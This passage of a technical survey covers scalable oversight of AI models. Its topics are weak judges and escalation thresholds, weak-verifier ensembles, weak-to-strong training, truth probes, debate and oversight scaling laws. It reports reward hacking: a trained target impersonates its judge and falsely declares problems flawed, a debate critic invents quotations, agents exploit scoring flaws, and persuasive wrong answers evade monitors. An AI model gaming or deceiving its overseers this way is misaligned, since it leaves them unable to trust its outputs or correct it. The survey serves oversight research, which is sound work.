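Kiyani and colleagues penalise error rates instead of single mistakes. They put a penalty $\lambda_1$ on the share of wrong answers that are accepted and a penalty $\lambda_2$ on the share of right answers that are rejected. This is equivalent to a penalty of $a = \lambda_1/\alpha_0$ for each wrong answer accepted and $b = \lambda_2/\alpha_1$ for each right answer rejected, where $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the shares of all answers that are wrong and right.

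The theorem assumes that the score is calibrated at every level, that all answers come from one fixed distribution, and that the strong check is always right and always costs the same. Even then, a calibrated score may not save any checks. If $W$ is the score of a randomly chosen answer, the policy's average cost per answer is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\min\{1,\; a(1-W),\; bW\}\bigr]$$

Suppose a target is right 80% of the time and $a = b = 10$. A judge that scores every answer 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but every score falls between the thresholds, so the supervisor has to check every answer, at a loss of 1 each. Another calibrated judge scores four fifths of the answers at 0.95 and the rest at 0.2. The system accepts the high-scoring group, at an expected loss of 0.5 per answer, and escalates the others. The average loss falls to 0.6 and the supervisor checks only one answer in five, but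 the system accepts about 4 wrong answers in every 100 without a check.

Kiyani and colleagues use the term sharpness for how often a score is close to 0 or 1. Sharp scores can safely reduce the number of answers that need checking only if they are also roughly calibrated. For example, a judge that scored every answer 0.99 would be very sharp but would let every wrong answer through.

### Adjusting the thresholds as answers arrive

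A supervisor usually can't assume that a judge is calibrated on new questions. Kiyani and colleagues therefore also propose an algorithm that learns the thresholds from the strong checks themselves. The supervisor sets a limit $\alpha$ on the share of wrong answers that the system accepts unchecked, and a limit $\beta$ on the share of right answers that it rejects unchecked. The algorithm always checks answers between the thresholds. It also checks a small random share of the answers outside them. When a check finds a wrong answer, the accept threshold $\tau$ moves:

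$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \frac{\eta}{q}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[w > \tau] - \alpha\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, $q$ is the probability that the algorithm checks an answer with this score, and $\mathbf{1}[w > \tau]$ is 1 if the wrong answer scored above the threshold and 0 if it didn't. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a wrong answer that scores above the threshold raises the threshold by 0.95 of a step, and one that scores below lowers it by 0.05 of a step. These movements balance when 5% of wrong answers score above the threshold. Dividing by $q$ makes up for how rarely the algorithm checks high-scoring answers. The reject threshold moves the same way when a check finds a right answer.

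The random checks are essential because without them, a judge could begin to give bad answers high scores, the system would accept them all, and the supervisor would have no evidence of the change.

The algorithm keeps to its limits for any sequence of questions and any judge, apart from an allowance that shrinks as evidence accumulates. After $N$ wrong answers, the share accepted is at most $\alpha + \Delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

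$$\Delta = \frac{1 + 2\eta/q_{\min}}{\eta N} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{N q_{\min}}} + \frac{\log(4/\delta)}{3 N q_{\min}}$$

and $q_{\min}$ is the lowest probability of a check. $N$ counts only wrong answers, so the guarantee takes longest to become useful for the most accurate targets. For example, with $\eta = 0.05$, $q_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the allowance is still 3 percentage points after 100,000 wrong answers. A target that is right 95% of the time would have to give two million answers to make that many mistakes. The experiments did much better than this worst case. With both limits at 5%, the final error rates were within one percentage point of the limits.

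The guarantee doesn't ensure less checking, because with a poor judge the algorithm can stay within its limits only by checking nearly every answer. It also applies only to the average over all answers, so a system could accept 5% of wrong answers overall but a far larger share in one subject.

### How many checks this saves

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on competition problems from MATH. GPT-4o mini wrote solutions, and DeepSeek-Chat gave each a weak score from 0 to 1. For the strong check, GPT-4o compared the final answer with the answer key. If the system rejected a solution, GPT-4o mini tried again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The table describes the weak scores. Its last column gives the Brier score of a judge whose score is always the target's overall accuracy.

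| Difficulty | Solutions that were right | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 92.2% | 0.88 | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| Level 3 | 82.7% | 0.84 | 0.128 | 0.143 |
| Level 5 | 47.9% | 0.74 | 0.203 | 0.250 |

On the easiest problems, the judge's probabilities were worse than predicting the same probability for every solution, because its scores averaged about 0.86 when 92% of the solutions were right. It still ranked the solutions well, and an algorithm that learns its own thresholds can use that ranking even if the probabilities are inaccurate.

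The algorithm reduced checking least on the hardest problems. At level 5, it reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks when it checked everything. The judge's scores were less decisive on these problems, so almost every gain in accuracy required more checking.

The savings were larger on small (4×4) Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o mini proposed one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat scored each digit, and a program made the strong checks by comparing digits with the solution. A single wrong digit often makes the puzzle unsolvable.

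| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both limits at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both limits at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| No strong checks | 33.6% | 0 |

With limits of 1%, the system needed 46% fewer checks and solved almost as many puzzles. With limits of 10%, it needed less than a quarter of the checks and got about half of their benefit.

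These results are better evidence for the policy than for weaker models' ability to oversee stronger ones. DeepSeek-Chat, which did the initial checks, was probably more capable than GPT-4o mini, whose answers it checked. Both strong checks also relied on known solutions, which a human expert wouldn't have.

### What happens when the target improves

A supervisor can't set up such a system once and leave it, because new targets make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes are harder for judges to spot. In an invented example, a target gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and catches 60% of the wrong ones. Then a better target gets 950 right, and the judge catches only 40% of the wrong answers. The middle column shows what would have happened if the judge had still caught 60%.

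| | Original target | Better target, same detection | Better target, lower detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Answers accepted | 850 | 875 | 885 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 (4.7%) | 20 (2.3%) | 30 (3.4%) |
| Answers flagged | 150 | 125 | 115 |
| Flags that are real errors | 60 (40%) | 30 (24%) | 20 (17%) |

The error rate among accepted answers falls from 4.7% to 3.4% because the target improved, even though the filter became less effective. The filter used to cut the error rate by more than half, from 10% to 4.7%, and now cuts it by about a third, from 5% to 3.4%. The reviewer also has to read almost six flagged answers to find one real error, up from two and a half. A supervisor who tracked only the error rate among accepted answers would wrongly conclude that oversight was improving.

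Most of the extra wasted time comes from the target's success. If $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $d$ the detection rate and $s$ the acceptance rate on correct answers, then the share of flags that are real errors is

$$\frac{e\,d}{e\,d + (1-e)(1-s)}$$

When the error rate $e$ falls but the judge still flags a tenth of the right answers, the share of flagged answers that are real errors drops from 40% to 24%. Weaker detection lowers it further to 17%. To get back to 40%, the judge would have to accept about 97% of right answers.

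Real judges may waste less of the reviewer's time than this but miss more errors, as some did in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Suppose a judge accepts 99% of the better target's right answers and catches 17% of its wrong ones. It flags about 18 answers, and nearly half of them are real errors, so the supervisor gets a short and useful list to review. But 4.2% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 5% with no judge, so the judge gives the supervisor almost no protection against errors.

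Even the weakened judge in the table is better than checking at random. Of the 115 answers it flags, 20 are wrong, while 115 random checks would find about six errors. However, 30 of the 50 errors are now among the accepted answers, where a reviewer would have to read about 30 answers to find each one. Escalation therefore still helps with the better target, but it misses most of the errors.

### Combining several weak judges

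If one judge misses too much, a supervisor can use several. A plain average of their scores works poorly because it counts a bad judge as much as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) found that the success rates of individual judges differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weighting the judges by quality raised accuracy by up to 11.2 points over a plain average, but those weights came from many marked answers.

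Their method, Weaver, estimates each judge's accuracy mostly without marked answers, by looking at how often the judges agree. It turns each score into a yes-or-no vote and discards judges of very low quality. Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $S_i$ be the vote of judge $i$. Weaver assumes that, once we know whether the answer is right, one judge's vote carries no further information about another's. Then

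$$P(S_i, S_j) = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} P(S_i \mid Y=y)\,P(S_j \mid Y=y)\,P(Y=y)$$

The left side of the equation comes from counting votes. The overall share of right answers, $P(Y=1)$, comes from marking about 1% of the data. That leaves the judges' accuracies as the only unknowns, and with enough judges there are enough equations to solve for them.

The idea is easiest to follow if each judge $i$ gives the correct verdict with the same probability $p_i$ on right and wrong answers. The rate $A_{ij}$ at which two judges agree then satisfies

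$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Suppose judges A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If all three are more accurate than chance, we can work out without marking any answers that A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%.

Weaver then combines the votes with Bayes' rule, which in this simple case gives each vote a weight of $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. The weights are 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.41 for C, so if A disagrees with both of the others, Weaver follows A, whereas a majority vote would follow B and C.

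When judges share errors, this method overestimates their accuracy. Suppose A and B have the same accuracies as before but make many of the same mistakes, so they agree on 84% of answers. The equations now estimate A's accuracy at 98%, B's at 86% and C's at 58%. Because the method treats agreement on shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy, it gives more weight to A and B and less to C, the independent judge. This is a practical concern because Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

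Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question. They scored the answers with 33 open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters, some of them chat models acting as judges and the others reward models. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on average across GPQA Diamond, MATH500 and two sets of MMLU-style questions.

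| How the answer was chosen | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about four fifths of the gap between taking the first answer and choosing perfectly. Its average was slightly higher than that of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which scored 86.7% with one answer per question.

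Weaver's task is easier than oversight in one respect, because it only has to rank one right answer first out of 100 and can misjudge many of the others. A supervisor who receives a single answer needs to know whether it is right, which selection accuracy doesn't measure. Weaver also did poorly on AIMO 2024, a set of hard maths problems, because very few of the candidate answers were correct. One variant groups questions by the share of sampled answers that are right, which a supervisor without an answer key wouldn't know.

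Most of the judges were not much weaker than the target, either. In a smaller version of the test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and judges of 8 billion parameters or fewer scored them. Accuracy was 57.2% when the most common answer was chosen and 70.0% when Weaver chose, close to the 71.6% that Llama 3.3 70B reached with its own most common answer. The small judges checked a small model's work, not the larger model's, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe this as weak-to-strong verification.

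Ensembles of up to 15 judges improved on the best single judge by at most 8.5%. Later additions contributed little because the judges shared biases on hard questions.

To avoid running so many judges, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for judging by up to 99.97%. The small model scored answers from Llama 3.3 70B, which is the closest the study comes to a small model overseeing a large one. However, it was trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest, so the test questions were similar to those in training. Question-only predictors also did well on familiar kinds of questions but poorly on others.

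### Weak labels as a training signal

A supervisor can also use a weak model's judgements earlier, to train the strong model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, started this line of work at OpenAI. They were interested in how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. The experiment has three steps:

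1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They summarised the result as the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

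If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student trained on its labels 75% and the student trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

In Burns and colleagues' experiments with base models from the GPT-4 family, students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tests, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. When predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

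Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, although larger students copied fewer. To reduce this, Burns and colleagues gave weight to the student's own opinion during training. The student's target became a mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)$$

where $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability for "yes" and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student favours "yes", the target is 0.65, so the student learns to overrule its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little, or did harm, when the two models were close in size.

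Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models that have learned from human text may imitate human mistakes more easily than these students imitated a small model's. The students had also probably seen similar tasks, answered at a human level, in their pretraining data, and knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025) added correctness prediction to this method in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained the student to estimate P(IK), using questions with known answers from another dataset. When the estimate was above 0.8, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise, it trained on the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The table gives the PGR for a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters and a supervisor with 1.8 billion.

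| Test | Supervisor's labels only | With the student's opinion mixed in | Choice based on P(IK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 21% | 21% | 45% |

These percentages are shares of the gap between supervisor and ceiling accuracy, so the gains in accuracy are smaller. On SciQ, the gap was 9.6 points, so the rise from 45% to 71% added 2.5 points of accuracy.

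The method depends on P(IK) working on new tasks, where its performance was uneven. After training on science questions from a dataset called ARC, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.893 on SciQ, 0.636 on WinoGrande, a harder test of common sense, and 0.477 on GSM8K, which is no better than chance. On maths, the method would therefore have chosen between the two sources of labels roughly at random. The method also reverses the roles in the argument for oversight, because the strong model's confidence determines when the supervisor is ignored. When that confidence is misplaced, the strong model trains on its own mistakes.

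A high PGR on one pair of models may not carry over to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment in which a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a student with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent a week on methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. But the agents also exploited flaws in the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production.

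### Training on a weak model's most confident labels

A weak model's confidence can also determine how much each of its labels counts. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) tested this with preference labels, which mark the better of two responses to a request. Developers use these labels to make chat models more helpful and less harmful, but collecting them from people is expensive.

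The weak labellers had 125 million and 500 million parameters. Each trained on 30% of the human labels and then labelled the other 70% of the pairs. If it gives the two responses the scores $r^+$ and $r^-$, with $r^+$ the higher, its confidence is

$$C = 2\,\sigma(r^+ - r^-) - 1, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The confidence $C$ is 0 when the labeller rates the responses as equally good, and 0.8 when it gives its preferred response a 90% chance of being better. Afzali and colleagues tried training on only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence, and also training on all the labels, with each weighted by $C$.

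The score is the share of test requests on which a separate reward model rated the trained model's response higher than one from before the preference training. The table averages this score over three sets of requests from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Labels used for training | OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels for the same 70% of pairs | 65.7% | 60.4% |
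| All of the weak model's labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| The weak model's most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Human labels for all the pairs | 70.4% | 65.6% |
| The weak model's labels, weighted by confidence | 71.8% | 72.7% |

The most confident 30% of weak labels clearly outperformed human labels for the same pool of pairs. They performed about as well as human labels for all the pairs, and only the weighted version did better for both models. These results still depended on human labelling, because the weak model had been trained on human labels for 30% of the pairs.

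The size of the gain is uncertain. Afzali and colleagues trained each model once, and their paper gives two different scores for what appears to be the same human baseline. For the OPT model on the combined requests, the baseline scored 64.4% in one comparison and 71.5% in another, while confidence weighting scored 69.9%. Each trained model was also scored relative to its own starting point, which had learned from the same source of labels, so a worse starting point could make the improvement look larger. A direct comparison partly addresses this concern. With Qwen2.5-7B, the reward model gave higher scores to the responses from confidence-weighted training than to those from human-label training more than half of the time on all four datasets.

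Preference labels don't measure whether a response is correct. People disagree about which of two responses is better and sometimes mislabel them, so human labels are noisy and a consistent labeller can do better. A maths answer key doesn't have this noise, and a weak model that disagrees with it is nearly always wrong. The reward model used to score the results also measures how good a response seems, so a persuasive wrong answer could count as an improvement.

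The result also does not show that the weak labellers' confident labels were accurate. Their labels matched people's only 63% to 69% of the time. High confidence probably picked out pairs in which one response was clearly better, which make good training examples. It also picked out some meaningless pairs. In one, both responses to a question about avoiding taxes were about downloading something instead. The labeller disagreed with the human label and gave its own choice a confidence of 0.9999.

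The labels also stopped helping when the strong model's responses changed. In another test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept writing new responses during training, and the weak model labelled them as they came. After training, the Qwen model scored 55.1% on the combined requests, compared with 85.3% when a dedicated reward model supplied the labels. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to the weak model having learned from older responses that differed from the new ones.

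If a supervisor uses the same judge to train the target and to filter its answers, the judge's detection rate should fall, because training removes the kinds of error the judge penalises and leaves those it accepts. To measure how many errors remain, the supervisor would need a check that was not used in training.

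## Tasks without answer keys and models that may deceive

Nearly all the predictors described so far needed answers that someone could mark, as an independent check does. But a supervisor needs predictors most for work that nobody can mark reliably. Most of the target models in those studies also had no incentive to fool the predictor. These problems can occur together, because a model can more easily mislead a supervisor who can't mark its work.

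### The cost of labels

A short answer needs only one label, right or wrong, but a long answer needs more. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note that accurate labels for errors in long reasoning are slow and expensive to produce. They collected answers in several fields, with expert notes on the errors. The experts marked 222 of 319 answers to medical exam questions as reliable, meaning that the question and its options were unambiguous and ready to use. The collection has only 40 answers on US contract and evidence law, with labels for 522 sentences.

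A right-or-wrong label also doesn't show whether a judge found the actual error. A judge may reject a faulty proof because of a sound step, and this will still count as a success in its detection rate. Recchia and colleagues argue that such a judge is less likely to succeed on new problems. One of their coding tests therefore uses arguments that give the right verdict on a program but misidentify its faults.

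### Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones

If people can grade only easy tasks, a supervisor could train a predictor on those and use it on harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. It works only if the predictor learns something that both kinds of task share, such as how the model represents a true statement. Predictors have often transferred poorly between datasets, even when the datasets did not differ much in difficulty.

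Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the idea with probes on two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B:

1. Write two versions of a prompt that asks whether a claim is true, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No".
2. Record the model's activations at the end of each version, and subtract the average activation for that ending.
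3. Train a linear probe on an easy task with labels, comparing the size of two numbers.
4. Use the same probe, without further training, on harder tasks.

If $\hat\phi^+$ and $\hat\phi^-$ are the adjusted activations for "Yes" and "No", and $w$ is the direction that the probe has learned, the score is

$$\text{score} = w \cdot (\hat\phi^+ - \hat\phi^-)$$

One of the harder tasks was to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. On the 70B model, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, even though it had trained only on number comparisons. Methods that trained on unlabelled command sequences never exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of those sequences were safe. On the 8B model, the easy-to-hard probe reached only 0.67. An unlabelled method reached 0.75 on that model when half its training sequences were malicious, so the activations contained useful information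 that the probe did not pick up.

The researchers also tested whether irrelevant features misled the predictors. They used pairs of model-written solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and changed one at random. Adding a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with the changed solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. A probe trained on number comparisons can't learn to ignore endorsements, because that data contains none.

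Another test mixed the GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no agreed right answer. A good predictor would give very high or very low scores to the solutions and intermediate scores to the opinions. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method that used no labels from the mixed data gave almost as extreme scores to the opinions as to the solutions. A supervisor could therefore mistake a confident score for evidence that a question has a definite answer.

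Even the "hard" maths in this study was at grade-school level, so it was far closer in difficulty to the training task than work that experts can't mark would be. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes transfer well among simple facts but poorly to harder factual tasks, however the prompt is worded. One of those tasks involves counting within a list of five cities, and even a probe trained on it had an AUROC of only about 0.8.

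### Truth and accepted opinion

Labels written by people raise a further problem, because a predictor trained on them could learn to recognise either true answers or answers that informed people would accept. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". Where the answer key is right, both rules fit the training data equally well, and a test built the same way can't distinguish them. The rules give different results only where people are wrong or don't yet know the answer.

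A predictor trained on answer keys can learn their errors. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A predictor trained on medical answer keys from 1970 could have been perfectly calibrated against those keys and still have given the bacterial explanation a low score. Testing it on more questions from the same textbooks would not have exposed the fault. This matters for oversight because the most valuable answers from a very capable model may be the ones that contradict its supervisors.

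Some methods avoid human labels altogether. Contrast-consistent search, one of the unlabelled methods that Canavan and colleagues tested, relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. If a probe gives the "Yes" version the probability $p^+$ and the "No" version $p^-$, training minimises

$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A probe that detects truth satisfies both conditions, but so does a probe that detects any other feature found in exactly one claim of each pair. For example, a probe that gives 1 to every claim the prompt's character agrees with and 0 to its negation also has zero loss. In a test on politicians' statements, almost every method, including the easy-to-hard probe, followed political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when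 the prompt asked about accuracy.

Without an answer key, peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps a separate model predict what other participants will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied it to four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which was instructed to deceive, and used a model with 135 million parameters to make the predictions. Training on these scores recovered most of the accuracy that training for deception had removed. However, a single deceptive copy among honest ones is a favourable case. Like Weaver, the method could also count shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

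### Tasks with exact checkers

Some very hard tasks do have reliable labels. A proof checker is a program that uses fixed rules to test every step of a proof written in a formal language. It works regardless of how the proof was found, and it can be less capable than the proof's author. In 2026, AI systems wrote computer-checked proofs that settled problems experts had failed to solve for decades. These proofs give researchers labels for problems that existing answer keys don't cover, and the labels don't depend on what mathematicians believed beforehand. Researchers could now train a predictor on school problems and test it on research problems.

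The checker confirms only the formal statement, so a person still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended question. Code has a similar problem. Formal proofs can cover some programs, but most checks run a program on a limited set of inputs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debates between models exposed mismatches between a coding benchmark's tests and the tasks they were supposed to check.

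Advice, research judgement and policy have no equivalent of a proof checker. Whether advice was good depends on what the person wanted and on how the rejected options would have turned out, which nobody observes. It may take years to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile. People disagree about the aims of a policy as well as its effects, and a country can't try two policies from the same starting point. Supervisors least need a predictor for tasks that have a checker, because they can run the checker instead. Labels from a proof checker would help with tasks such as advice only if predictors trained on them also worked on those tasks, and transfer between much more similar tasks has been unreliable.

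### Training against the judge

When a predictor's score becomes the reward in training, the target learns to produce whatever scores well, including wrong answers that the predictor overrates. In a simple hypothetical example, 60% of a target's answers are correct and score 0.9, 39% are obviously wrong and score 0.1, and 1% are wrong but persuasive and score 0.99. The predictor's AUROC is 0.975, since it ranks 39 of every 40 wrong answers below the correct ones. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its score, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

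| Rounds of training | Average score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 96% |
| 40 | 0.94 | 57% |
| 80 | 0.99 | 3% |

The judge never changes, but its AUROC falls to almost zero because nearly all the remaining wrong answers are the persuasive ones. A supervisor who sees only the average score would think the target was still improving. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a large sample also favors persuasive wrong answers, though less strongly.

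Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a target model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, using the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The judge solved about 67% of the problems itself. The target started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

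They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If $s$ is the acceptance rate on correct answers, $d$ the detection rate on wrong ones, $\pi$ the share of answers that are correct and $m$ the share that the judge accepts, then

$$\text{MCC} = (s + d - 1)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{m(1-m)}}$$

The reward kept rising during training while the judge's reliability steadily fell. The target's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The target had learned to impersonate the judge in its answers, declare problems flawed and write in an authoritative tone. About 90% of its answers included the impersonation when training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial.

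A developer could use an answer key to stop training when accuracy peaked, but would otherwise see only the rising reward. Replacing the judge with an exact answer checker produced a peak accuracy of 77.3%, so the judge's errors also lowered accuracy somewhat before the decline began.

These results concern an outside judge. A target model's report of its own confidence would probably be even easier to inflate, because the target writes it. Kadavath and colleagues say that their work doesn't address models that learn to deceive to earn reward, and that intentional deception would counteract the trends they found in honest self-evaluation.

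### Debate and consultancy with weak judges

In debate, two models as strong as the target argue for opposing answers and a weak judge picks a winner. The hope is that each debater will help the judge by exposing the other's errors. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions the model.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods with direct answering, in which the judge answers without help. Gemini Pro 1.5 made the arguments, and it and three weaker models served as judges. The nine tasks included maths, logic, science and reading, and each question had two possible answers.

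Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat direct answering on most of the reading tests, where only the debaters could see the article. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the benefit was small or absent. GPT-3.5 improved, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without the debate.

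A variant in which the model chose which answer to defend is closer to real oversight. The consultant chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the task type, and judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. This is probably the study's most useful result for a supervisor worried about a persuasive target.

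Elasky and colleagues studied when an opponent helps. A model proposed a solution, a second copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The table shows how much debate improved macro F1 over consultancy. Yang and colleagues used the same score for self-assessment.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
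| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. gpt-oss-20B did its own check in 67–82% of its correct verdicts with consultancy, but in only 16–31% with debate. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, so a supervisor could leave out the rebuttals. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a critic, a supervisor can measure whether it is better than the judge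 at spotting wrong solutions and whether the judge checks its claims.

A small judge may do better with a format other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, this raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by an average of 6.3% compared with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

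People may benefit from debate more than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed people debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and didn't improve after consultancy. Judgements people made with high confidence after the debate were more reliable, so their stated confidence could help identify which verdicts to check again.

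Model judges in that study had mixed results. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Larger panels of model judges didn't help significantly.

The debaters in these comparisons were not trained to win. Kenton and colleagues trained for this in their 2026 maths experiment by adding a critic whose reward rose when the judge rejected the solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. This closed 45% of the gap between the peak accuracy reached with the judge alone and that reached with the exact checker.

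The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the other player of misreading the problem. A rebuttal from the solver partly made up for the weaker judge. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training still restored its accuracy to about the usual peak. They describe this as a mild test, and a model that had learned to deceive might respond differently. They also haven't tested debate training on tasks without a clear right answer.

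### How success changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the players' ratings in a particular game are $E_{\text{overseer}}$ and $E_{\text{opponent}}$, the overseer wins with probability

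$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

The chance is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the opponent is 200 points ahead, and 9% when it is 400 points ahead.

A generally capable model may still be poor at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues relate the rating in each game to a rating $g$ for general ability:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

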